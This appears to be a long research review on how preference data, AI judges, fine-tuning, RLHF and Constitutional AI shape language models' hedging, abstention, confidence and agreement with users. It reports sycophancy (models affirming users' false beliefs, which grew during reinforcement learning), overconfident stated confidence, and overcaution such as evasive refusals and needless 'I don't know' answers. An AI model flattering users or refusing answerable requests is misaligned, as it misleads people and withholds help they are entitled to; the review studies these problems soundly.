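Raters may also prefer responses that defer to the user's opinion. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or less assertive. A statistical model fitted to these features predicted the rater's choice correctly for 71.3 per cent of unseen pairs, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though more truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. Any single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points.

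In a second experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response. But for the misconceptions that Claude 2 found most plausible, the agreeing response still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

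Five crowdworkers judged each pair, and they also tended to choose the correction with an explanation over the agreeing response, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the false beliefs themselves, and the researchers did not let them use the internet. The agreeing responses were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used a reward model to help pick each one from 4,096 attempts. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether a well-written falsehood can fool people than of whether they enjoy agreement.

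When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of several responses, two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured declined. During reinforcement learning with the same reward model, two forms increased. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier training probably contributed to it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* re-examined the link between preference data and agreement in 2026. The Meta researchers used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its labels matched human judgements on about 92 per cent of a test sample. The table gives a margin for each data set, in percentage points, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen response agreed more than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agreed less. Chatbot Arena contains votes from people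 who use an open website to compare models, and Community Alignment contains choices made by annotators in five countries.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the data that Sharma and colleagues used, raters favoured agreement much more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong on a moral or personal matter. Much of the preference for agreement there is therefore appropriate. More worryingly, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most strongly in the cases that called for correction, and their overall margin for agreement rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high.

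Chatbot Arena voters compared responses in their own conversations, while the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF only imagined that they had written the requests. People may find agreement harder to resist when the belief is their own, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure. Even when agreement is mostly appropriate in a dataset, a reward model trained on it may learn to reward agreement in general instead of agreement with valid claims.

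### AI judges and uncertain wording

Developers increasingly use language models to compare responses, both in constitutional training and in tests such as WildBench. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five language models as judges. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the candidate answer was correct. The researchers added hedging or strengthening phrases to the candidate answers without changing their content. The table covers 844 correct answers written by GPT-4.

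| Judge | Accepted with plain wording | Accepted with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Llama-3-8B rejected half of the correct answers that contained a hedge, even when given the reference answer. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception on this task, but it lost accuracy on a second task, in which the judge had to pick the correct one of two responses. When only the correct response had a hedge, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 92.9 to 86.3 per cent, and Llama-3-8B's from 77.0 to 46.8.

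Such errors are large enough to change a ranking. When both models' responses were worded plainly, Llama-3-70B rated GPT-4o's above the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 58.6 per cent of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses only, that share fell to 22.8 per cent. A developer who relied on that judge would conclude that the more humble model was much worse. Larger judges were generally less sensitive to wording in these tests, so newer judges may do better.

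In the same study, nine people judged versions of 100 of the answers, three people for each kind of wording. They had the reference answers and were judging correctness, not which answer they preferred. Their accuracy was 87.3 per cent on both plain and strengthened answers and 87.0 per cent on hedged ones. When people know the right answer, a hedge hardly affects their verdict. This makes it more plausible that raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed errors because they used confidence as a stand-in for facts they had not checked.

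### Readers who must decide whether to rely on an answer

Zhou and colleagues showed 25 readers answers from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. Each reader saw 106 questions about little-known capitals, so that they would have to go by the wording of the answers. Only one reader in 25 relied on the answer when it began with a strong hedge, "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Milder phrases were much less effective, and 64 per cent relied on "I believe it's", the same share as for "I'm fairly certain it's". Readers relied on plain answers 86 per cent of the time, so a model that states a guess without a hedge in effect presents it as certain.

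Three further groups of 25 people played a 50-round game with full answers and feedback after each round. In each round, a player who relied on Marvin gained a point if he was right and lost one if he was wrong, while a player who looked up the answer scored nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong.

In one group, Marvin used strengthening phrases when he was right and hedges when he was wrong. These players chose correctly 97 per cent of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99 per cent of the strengthened answers and about 1 per cent of the hedged ones.

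For the second group, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. Players chose correctly 76 per cent of the time in those rounds and only 86 per cent of the time in the remaining 30, although his wording was now reliable. They also began to rely on hedged answers slightly more often, even though every hedged answer was wrong. For the third group, Marvin hedged five correct answers in the early rounds. These players chose correctly only 66 per cent of the time at first, but then improved to 98 per cent. Needless hedging therefore reduced correct choices more at first, but the effect of false confidence lasted longer. The groups were small, and the researchers had removed the worst-scoring fifth of participants to screen out people who were not trying, which probably makes the results look better than they otherwise would.

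In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to read a model's answer with its explanation and estimate the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, or to its own answer being true.

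The 122 people who read ordinary explanations tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. For the other 179, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and the confidence expressed at the start. Readers gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident. They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, even if the extra text didn't improve accuracy, so a hedge followed by a long explanation may lose part of its effect. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

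The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. People used to a more reliable assistant would overestimate its accuracy on such a set, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary use. The effect of the wording doesn't depend on this choice of questions.

Jain and colleagues also gave raters an AI assistant for checking facts. Raters relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, even though its confidence figures were fairly well calibrated. Their trust was more appropriate when it displayed only search results and quotations. Because the first display combined several elements, the confidence figure may not have caused the overreliance. But even an accurate figure of 50 per cent may have little effect on a reader who has already seen a verdict and an argument for it. In their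 review of earlier work, Jain and colleagues report that numerical confidence does not reliably improve people's sense of when to trust an AI. They cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues as evidence that expressing doubt in words may be more effective.

The assistant's confidence was more useful for deciding whether the assistant or people should judge a sentence. The assistant judged 87.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly, well above the human raters' accuracy. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right on 60.5 per cent, while the majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3 per cent. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, and also giving them the search evidence raised it to 91.3 per cent. This is one of the clearer cases of abstention improving a result, and it depended on people doing better than the assistant on the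 sentences it left to them.

Whether a reader checks an answer also depends on the situation. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered medical questions with help from a language model, and some saw marks showing how uncertain the model was. In comments afterwards, some said that marks on individual words had guided them to what needed checking, while others wrote "I trusted the AI". Many people checked answers even without marks, which the researchers attribute partly to the seriousness of medical questions and partly to the prominent links and search tool on the screen.

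### When a disliked hedge is still useful

Hedges can be useful to readers even if raters mark them down. The scoring from the Marvin game allows a rough test of this on the answers that real models gave to Zhou and colleagues. Strengthened answers were right 53 per cent of the time, so relying on one gains only 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06 points on average. Hedged answers were right 32 per cent of the time, so relying on one loses 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 points. A reader who looks up every hedged answer avoids that loss, so even the clumsy hedging of 2023 carried useful information. Yet the reward model scored hedged wording far below the rest.

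The benefit depends on how strong the hedge is. In the earlier example of the 100 questions, hedging on a half-sure answer beat abstaining only if users checked more than about 91 per cent of the hedged answers. The 25 readers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment chose to look up just over 90 per cent of the hedged answers, almost exactly the break-even point, but only 36 per cent of those hedged with "I believe it's". Readers who behaved like this would be better off with "I don't know" than with a mild hedge, so the phrases that sound most natural in conversation may be the least safe when the model is only half sure.

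Raters' dislike of a reply is sometimes good evidence that it is unhelpful. The reply that offered regular gin in place of sloe gin was clearly unhelpful, and so is a reply that hedges and gives no answer. Raters don't need to know the right answer to recognise that a reply doesn't give one.

As in the birthday example, the answers raters prefer differ from the answers that lead to better decisions when raters can't tell whether the doubt is justified. The conflict is probably greatest for obscure facts, where raters are least able to check the answer and hedging is most justified. Giving raters the correct answer, or evidence from a search, should bring their preferences closer to what improves decisions.

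Experiments with crowdworkers can show how people read a phrase, but they leave out much of what makes a hedge useful or tiresome. Marvin's players had no knowledge of the capitals to weigh against its answers, could look things up effortlessly, and got the same pay whatever they scored. Someone with a deadline may ignore a hedge that these players acted on, and an expert may need it less. Fifty rounds are also too few to show whether people stop noticing hedges they see every day. Jain and colleagues found that as their raters gained practice, search evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

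## Experiments with supervised fine-tuning on examples of hedging and refusal

Raters who can't check an answer may prefer a confident guess to an honest hedge. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the developer supplies the humble reply. The developer must then work out which questions deserve such a reply, and this differs between models because each knows different things. Most experiments follow the same recipe:

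1. Ask the model a set of questions with known answers and mark its replies.
2. Keep an ordinary answer as the target for each question it got right. For the rest, either make "I don't know" the target or keep the correct answer and add a marker of doubt.
3. Fine-tune the model on these targets.
4. Test it on new questions, preferably on other subjects.

Some researchers also use this relabelling to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The method dates back to two papers from late 2023, *R-Tuning* and *Alignment for Honesty*.

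### Adding a marker of doubt

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters answer each training question once. They then trained each model to give the correct answer in every case, followed by "I am sure" if its own attempt had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. They treat an "unsure" reply as a refusal, although it is a hedge.

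They measured the result by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. They ranked the answers from most to least confident, calculated the share of answers that were right up to and including each right answer, and averaged those shares. If four answers in order of confidence are right, right, wrong and right, the shares are 100, 100 and 75 per cent, so the score is about 92 per cent. The measure covers every confidence threshold, so a model can't raise its score just by becoming more cautious.

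The table gives the score after ordinary fine-tuning, then the score after R-Tuning. ParaRel contains short factual questions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The researchers trained on half the subjects in each dataset.

| Model | ParaRel, trained subjects | ParaRel, other subjects | MMLU, trained subjects | MMLU, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 92.9 → 93.2 | 68.4 → 69.4 | 24.2 → 25.0 | 26.1 → 24.8 |
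| LLaMA-7B | 93.3 → 93.6 | 78.1 → 74.6 | 58.2 → 59.1 | 66.4 → 68.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 94.0 → 94.4 | 64.1 → 77.3 | 51.9 → 68.9 | 67.4 → 77.4 |

R-Tuning improved the two smaller models little over ordinary fine-tuning, and each did worse on one set of unfamiliar subjects. The largest model gained 10 to 17 points in three columns of the results, but in two of those, ordinary fine-tuning had left it well behind the 7B model, so part of its gain reflects a weak baseline. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right. Training on a mixture of five datasets gives better evidence of a general skill, because R-Tuning then scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning at every model size, even on a sixth dataset held out of training.

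A variant of the method needs no answer key. The researchers sampled ten replies to each question and attached "I am unsure" to the half of the questions on which the replies disagreed most. This variant beat the original in eight of twelve comparisons. In all twelve, it also beat an ordinarily fine-tuned model that answered each question ten times during the test and used the agreement among its answers as its confidence. A model can apparently learn to predict its own inconsistency, which would avoid the computation needed to answer repeatedly. But the choice of half is arbitrary, so a model that could correctly answer nine-tenths of the questions would still learn to express doubt about half of them.

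The researchers also tested the models on questions with no valid answer, such as questions about made-up concepts. R-Tuned models refused 87 to 99 per cent of them, compared with 1 to 35 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, even though the prompt for the ordinary models allowed refusal. However, a model that had become reluctant to answer any question would get the same result.

### Counting the answers lost

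Yang and colleagues measured that reluctance directly with scores that compare the model before and after training. The prudence score is how often the trained model abstains on questions that neither version answers correctly. The over-conservativeness score is how often it abstains on questions that the earlier version answered correctly.

Their honesty score is the average of prudence and 100 minus over-conservativeness. A model that never abstains and one that always abstains both score 50.

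They sampled ten replies from LLaMA2-Chat-13B to each of 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and built several training sets. The simplest set treats a question as known if at least one of the ten replies is right. Another uses the same rule but adds words of confidence to the known answers, such as "I'm absolutely certain that". The Multisample set includes all ten replies as separate examples but replaces each wrong one with "I don't know". The table shows the results on new trivia questions and on Non-AmbigQA, another set of factual questions.

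| Method | TriviaQA: prudence | TriviaQA: over-conservativeness | Non-AmbigQA: prudence | Non-AmbigQA: over-conservativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Prompt that permits abstention | 33.8 | 12.5 | 19.8 | 5.0 |
| One right reply in ten | 47.7 | 9.9 | 31.0 | 9.8 |
| The same, with words of confidence | 58.9 | 10.7 | 51.1 | 13.6 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 64.7 | 24.4 |

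The labelling rules set different thresholds for answering. The one-in-ten rule teaches the model to answer even when it has only a 10 per cent chance of being right, which would suit a test that gives one point for a correct answer and deducts a ninth of a point for an error. Multisample is stricter. If three replies in ten are right, the training data pair that question with "I don't know" seven times and with an answer three times. During testing the model gives its most probable reply, so it should tend to abstain when its chance of being right is below about half. This probably explains why Multisample has both the highest prudence and the most over-abstention.

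The honesty score gives both kinds of mistake equal weight as percentages, although a model that knows most of the answers has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to avoid. The original model got 73.7 per cent of the trivia questions right. Out of 100 questions, Multisample therefore gave up about 12 right answers and avoided at most 18 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if wrong answers do little harm. The prompt alone gave up about nine right answers to avoid at most nine wrong ones, so the training clearly improved on asking the model to be careful.

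Yang and colleagues also tested helpfulness on summaries, creative writing and other general requests. GPT-4's average rating of the responses, on a scale of 1 to 10, was 8.62 before training, 8.61 after training with words of confidence and 8.56 after Multisample. A second AI judge also found almost no change. This is reassuring, because a model trained to decline trivia questions might also have started declining requests such as writing a poem. These ratings don't measure how often the model stops answering factual questions it knows the answer to. The over-conservativeness score measures that loss.

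### Doubt within longer answers

A detailed answer can contain both well-known facts and guesses, so a single label for the whole answer is too coarse. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) studies such answers in instruction tuning, which turns a language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on requests and good responses. Detailed examples make a model more informative, but they also contain much that is unfamiliar to it. One widely used dataset, for instance, trains models to cite "(Klämbt, 2009)" for a statement about brain cells.

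The researchers split each training response into single claims and estimated how familiar each was to the model. To score the "2" in the claim that Paris has 2 million inhabitants, they looked at the other words the model might have written in its place. If the model gave a probability of 0.3 to words that mean the same as "2" and 0.6 to words that contradict it, the score was 0.3/0.9, or one third. They multiplied the scores of all the words in the claim and subtracted the result from 1 to get the claim's uncertainty. They counted the most uncertain quarter of all claims as unfamiliar.

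The researchers' first method, UNITcut, removes the unfamiliar claims before training. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B with different mixtures of training data, asking the trained models for biographies and for descriptions of subjects absent from Wikipedia. They measured truthfulness as the share of claims that a fact-checking system confirmed. To measure informativeness, they had GPT-4o compare each response with one from a baseline model and told it to ignore whether the claims were true.

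Removing unfamiliar claims raised truthfulness in every comparison. For Llama trained on all of LFRQA, a dataset of long answers in specialist fields, truthfulness on biographies rose from 50 to 71 per cent. Llama's informativeness fell in all 16 of its comparisons, so much of the gain came from saying less, the same trade-off as accepting lower coverage for higher selective accuracy. Qwen, the stronger model, had a smaller rise in truthfulness, but its informativeness also rose in 11 of 16 comparisons.

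*Stick to What You Know* (2026) criticizes UNITcut because a model's uncertainty is only a rough guide to what it knows, and because a response may depend on knowledge that doesn't appear in it. Removing unfamiliar claims doesn't help if the model also lacks the background needed to write the remaining ones.

The second method, UNITref, keeps the full response and adds a list of the claims the model is "not sure about". This had no significant effect on the truthfulness or informativeness of the answer, but the lists were poor at identifying false claims. Wu and colleagues averaged the percentage of false claims that were listed and the percentage of true claims that were left off, so flagging claims at random would score 50 per cent. Their models scored between about 50 and 55 per cent in the main comparisons.

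Suppose that half the claims in a biography are false, and that a model with a score of 54 per cent flags 33 per cent of the false claims and 25 per cent of the true ones. About 57 per cent of the flagged claims will then be false, compared with about 47 per cent of the others. A reader who checked only the flagged claims would miss two-thirds of the errors. The models were much better at predicting which claims their own uncertainty scores would mark, so they had learned the labels fairly well. But even the best cutoff on the actual uncertainty scores rarely reached 65 per cent, so the labels themselves were weak, and more training on them would not fix that.

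### Questions that no model should answer

Another approach uses requests that no model can meet, which avoids having to test what each model knows. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2024) assembled 930 of these for *HonestLLM* in six categories, including requests for live information, questions with false premises and tasks that need senses a model lacks. In one, a user asks how many subscribers a YouTube channel currently has. A helpful reply admits that the model can't look this up and explains how the user can.

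The researchers report that direct fine-tuning gave unsatisfactory results, so they split the training into two stages. Both use direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses instead of training it to imitate a single target. In the first stage, one response in each pair is honest and the other is not. In the second, both are honest and the better one is more useful overall. The researchers report that Llama3-8B improved by 65.3 per cent and Mistral-7B by 124.7 per cent on a combined score for honesty and helpfulness, which a language model assigned.

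These gains show that a model can admit ignorance and still give useful advice. None of the 930 requests calls for a plain answer, so the gains don't show whether the models kept answering questions they could answer. Some of the requests are also out of date. An assistant with web search can find a subscriber count, so a model trained to say it can't would now be abstaining needlessly.

In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) fine-tuned models on questions about invented terms, such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology". They argue that training a model on its own mistakes teaches it which facts it lacks, rather than how to recognise that it lacks a fact. To check that the terms were unfamiliar, they searched for them with three search engines and in a large collection of training text. Each question about an invented term also mentions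 a real one, and the target response explains the real term and says that the other doesn't seem to exist. This discourages blanket refusal, because a response must handle both terms correctly to pass.

The resulting dataset, HypoTermInstruct, replaced about 13 per cent of an ordinary instruction-tuning set. The researchers trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models with 100 training settings each. They matched every run that used the new examples with one that didn't, for a total of 800 runs. The table gives the median differences in percentage points. The invented terms in the test come from subjects that were not in the training set. The biography score is the share of claims that are true.

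| Model | Invented terms | Biographies | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma3-4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma3-4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

Gemma improved greatly and Llama hardly at all, so the same examples can have very different effects on different models. General knowledge declined only slightly. On questions about only real terms, both models said they lacked information 0.1 to 1.8 points more often, but they also ignored the terms less often. Overall, they gave slightly more substantive answers, so this is one of the few experiments with little sign of over-abstention.

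The fall in safety was significant only for the base models. The new examples contain no harmful requests, and the researchers suggest that the models learned to be as helpful as possible whenever they were not in doubt. Developers normally add safety training later, which may restore safety, but the researchers did not test this.

There is weaker evidence that training on invented terms teaches a model to detect gaps in its knowledge more generally. In one example, both versions of a model wrongly described the singer Liam Payne as an actor. The ordinary version then added a fictitious acting career, while the version trained on invented terms stopped there. But the researchers chose this example from the pair of runs with the largest difference in score, and the typical gain on biographies was less than one point. A model may learn to detect an unfamiliar name without learning to detect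 that it lacks a particular fact about a familiar one. In the birthday example, a model could have learned many facts about Adam Tauman Kalai but not his date of birth.

### Why "I don't know" spreads to known questions

Over-abstention after relabelling probably has several causes. The simplest is that one attempt is a poor test of knowledge. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model gets 50 right 90 per cent of the time, 30 half the time and 20 only 10 per cent of the time. If a researcher tests each question once, about 38 will receive the label "I don't know" (5 easy ones, 15 half-known ones and 18 hard ones). More than half of these labels fall on questions that the model can answer at least half the time. The other 15 half-known questions keep their answers, and the model has no way to distinguish them from the 15 that were relabelled, so it can learn only a general tendency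 to abstain on questions of that kind.

The identical wording of the labels may make this worse. Unlike ordinary questions, which each have their own answer, the relabelled questions all have the same short sentence as their target. Thousands of examples therefore make that reply more probable, and some of the increase is likely to carry over to similar-looking questions. Labels that go out of date during training may also contribute.

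The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that unnecessary refusals come more from partial knowledge than from a general reluctance to answer. They wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, whose answers the model could not have known, and collected another 1,000 that it very probably could answer. Multisample had a prudence score of 86.2 on the unknown questions but an over-conservativeness score of only 9.4 on the familiar ones. If training had made the model reluctant to answer in general, it would have abstained at similar rates on both. Its over-conservativeness was much higher, at 24.4, on Non-AmbigQA, where the original model had answered only about half the questions correctly and many of its correct answers were probably unreliable.

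If this explanation is right, labels that express degrees of confidence should work better than a choice between an answer and "I don't know". Adding expressions of confidence to the one-in-ten labels raised prudence from 34.2 to 79.9 on the unknown questions and reduced over-conservativeness from 8.0 to 3.6 on the familiar ones. The model became better at telling the two groups apart, not just more cautious. But on Non-AmbigQA the same change increased both scores, so it did not remove the conflict for partly known facts.

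Training a model on the correct answer to every question can make it lose more right answers than training it to abstain. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a comparison model on the same trivia questions, but used the correct answers where the other training sets had "I don't know". The model could hardly have known about a quarter of these answers. Its accuracy on the familiar questions fell from 100 to 87.7 per cent, while the models trained to abstain stayed at about 96 per cent.

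### Whether the gains carry over to new questions

Most of the improvement carries over to other datasets if their questions are also factual. Multisample's honesty score was 75.9 on TriviaQA and 70.2 on Non-AmbigQA. The fall came mostly from over-abstention, since prudence hardly changed. R-Tuning's results on unfamiliar subjects were more mixed. The gains from training on invented terms carried over to new invented terms but barely to biographies. These results suggest that fine-tuning can teach a model to recognise some kinds of ignorance beyond the facts in its training set, but that the skill weakens as the new questions become less like the old ones.

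The tests also cover a narrow range of tasks. They provide little evidence on whether a model trained on trivia will detect a doubtful step in a proof or an assumption in code. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026 probably have. Larger models store more facts and may predict better which questions they can answer, which would make the labels more accurate, but these experiments can't establish that.

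Search adds a further difficulty because the questions a model can answer depend on the documents it finds. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adapts R-Tuning to this setting. In one version, the training prompts include retrieved documents, and the target is a refusal only if the model can't answer even with them. Training on labels made without the documents would lead a model to refuse questions that the documents answer.

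### Training that changes deference to the user's opinion

Fine-tuning can also change how readily a model agrees with a user's false belief. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), by Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google, was an early attempt to reduce this agreement. They generated examples in which a user gives an opinion on a claim, but the correct response depends only on whether the claim is true. Fine-tuning on these examples made models less likely to follow the user's opinion on new prompts. The researchers left out claims the model couldn't judge by itself, which was sensible because a model that doesn't know whether a claim is true can't learn from the example when to disagree.

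Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training can also increase deference even when that isn't the goal. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they fine-tuned models on responses rewritten to sound warmer. The rewriting instructions called for "caring, personal language", reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, but required every factual detail to stay the same. The warmer models were still more likely to affirm users' false beliefs.

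If the rewriting followed its instructions, the examples contained no new false statements for the models to imitate. A plausible explanation is that, in ordinary writing, people who comfort someone also tend to agree with them, so training a model to comfort users makes it more likely to agree with them too. The instruction to validate feelings may have strengthened this link, since a model has to learn that "I understand why you're worried" does not mean "you're right". Training on warm responses that also correct the user would teach this distinction directly, much as the invented-term examples pair an admission of ignorance with a plain answer.

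## Experiments with human feedback and written principles

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, RLHF scores replies that the model writes itself, so any feature that raises the score tends to become more common. Both a confident tone and a refusal can raise the score. The experiments below mostly concern hedging and abstention. Deference to users' opinions and decisions comes up mainly in developers' published principles.

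### How refusals came to win comparisons

Anthropic ran into this problem in an early RLHF experiment. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with a model and compared two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with tasks such as editing a document and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful replies, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful one.

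The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then trained the language model to score higher on that reward model, with a very small penalty for moving away from its original behaviour.

Early versions gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained the model too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can probably score well on hostile prompts just by recognising them and replying "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than helping someone with a task. The model also had no thoughtful refusals to learn from after the first turn of a conversation, because the crowdworkers kept choosing the more harmful reply. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

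The same conflict appeared in the reward models. A reward model trained only on helpfulness choices did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness choices, and the reverse was also true. A reward model trained on both learned to reward help with ordinary requests and polite refusal of harmful ones. Larger reward models handled the mixture better. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times its normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness choices fell by 7.4 per cent in the smallest model but by only 1.5 per cent in the largest. Part of the trade-off therefore arose because small reward models could not distinguish ordinary requests from harmful ones.

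This task would be harder for a reward model that scores humility. A reward model can often identify a harmful request from its wording, but it can't determine from a trivia question's wording whether a particular model can answer correctly. A larger reward model might therefore reduce over-abstention less than it reduced needless refusals.

The final models were helpful, and much less harmful than models trained for helpfulness alone. Crowdworkers preferred the best model's replies to those of professional writers about 57 per cent of the time, although the researchers warn that this may not reflect real tasks. The larger models did better on standard tests after RLHF than before, except on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall.

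None of these results measures humility. Bai and colleagues did not focus on honesty, and their main test of it was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Larger models improved on it after RLHF, but the test forces a model to pick an option, so it doesn't measure whether the model would admit ignorance. The researchers did not expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest.

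### Constitutional AI and evasive refusals

Later that year, Anthropic tried to remove the evasive replies by replacing part of the human feedback with written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, attribute the earlier evasiveness to crowdworkers who had rewarded it. They wanted a model that still declined harmful requests but always explained why. Their procedure had these steps:

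1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. The model criticises its reply according to one of 16 principles, picked at random, and then rewrites it. It does this four times.
3. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten replies, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of replies to harmful prompts, and a second model judges which reply better fits a randomly chosen principle.
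5. A reward model learns from 182,831 of these judgements about harm and 135,296 human judgements about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The first reply recommends an app, and the rewritten one advises against hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.

Crowdworkers who compared the finished models in open-ended conversations found the constitutional models less harmful than the RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues report that the constitutional models were "virtually never evasive". However, each revision of the replies raised their score from a reward model for harmlessness and lowered their score from a reward model for helpfulness.

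The comparison also favoured the new method because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, while the older RLHF models had learned from raters without that instruction. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new instructions, and RLHF with better instructions might have achieved it too. This is encouraging for developers because it suggests that evasiveness depends heavily on what raters are told to value.

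With too much training, models developed a new kind of empty reply, adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers to most hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, although the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

The researchers also had to correct the judging model's overconfidence. When it reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave nearly all the probability to one reply. Training on these probabilities made the language model's replies more extreme, so they limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent. An overconfident judging model can distort training even if it usually picks the better reply.

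Constitutional AI's principles concerned harm, so it did not train or test humility either. Reading the reply is enough for a judge to check an explanation of what is wrong with a request, but not to check an admission of ignorance.

### Correcting a reward model's taste for confidence

Reward models can also favour confidence directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) had models follow each answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10. On a test of everyday knowledge, the models used a range of scores before training on preferences but mostly used the top of the scale afterwards.

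To test whether reward models could be responsible, the researchers made two copies of the same reply and added a random confidence score to each, between 7 and 10 for one and between 0 and 3 for the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the reply was the worse one in its original pair. The copies were otherwise identical, so the quality of the answer could not explain the preference.

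Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, named after PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO-M retrains the reward model on pairs of replies from existing comparison data, with a high or low confidence level added to each reply. The reward model learns to prefer high confidence on the chosen reply and low confidence on the rejected one.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores:

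1. Remove the stated confidence from the reply and let the reward model score the rest. Call this score r.
2. Keep a running average of recent scores, m.
3. Put the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, as s, and give the model the reward r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

Suppose the running average is 1. A reply that scores 2 gets a reward of 3 if the model states full confidence and 1 if it states no confidence. A reply that scores 0 gets −1 with full confidence and 1 with no confidence. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the reply scores above the running average.

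The table compares standard PPO with PPO-C for Llama3-8B, which had to answer without reasoning first. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Assigning confidence at random would give 50 per cent.

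| Test | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy | Right answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 6.8 → 3.2 | 91.1% → 90.6% | 65.1% → 58.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 17.3 → 4.6 | 76.4% → 77.0% | 58.2% → 58.4% |
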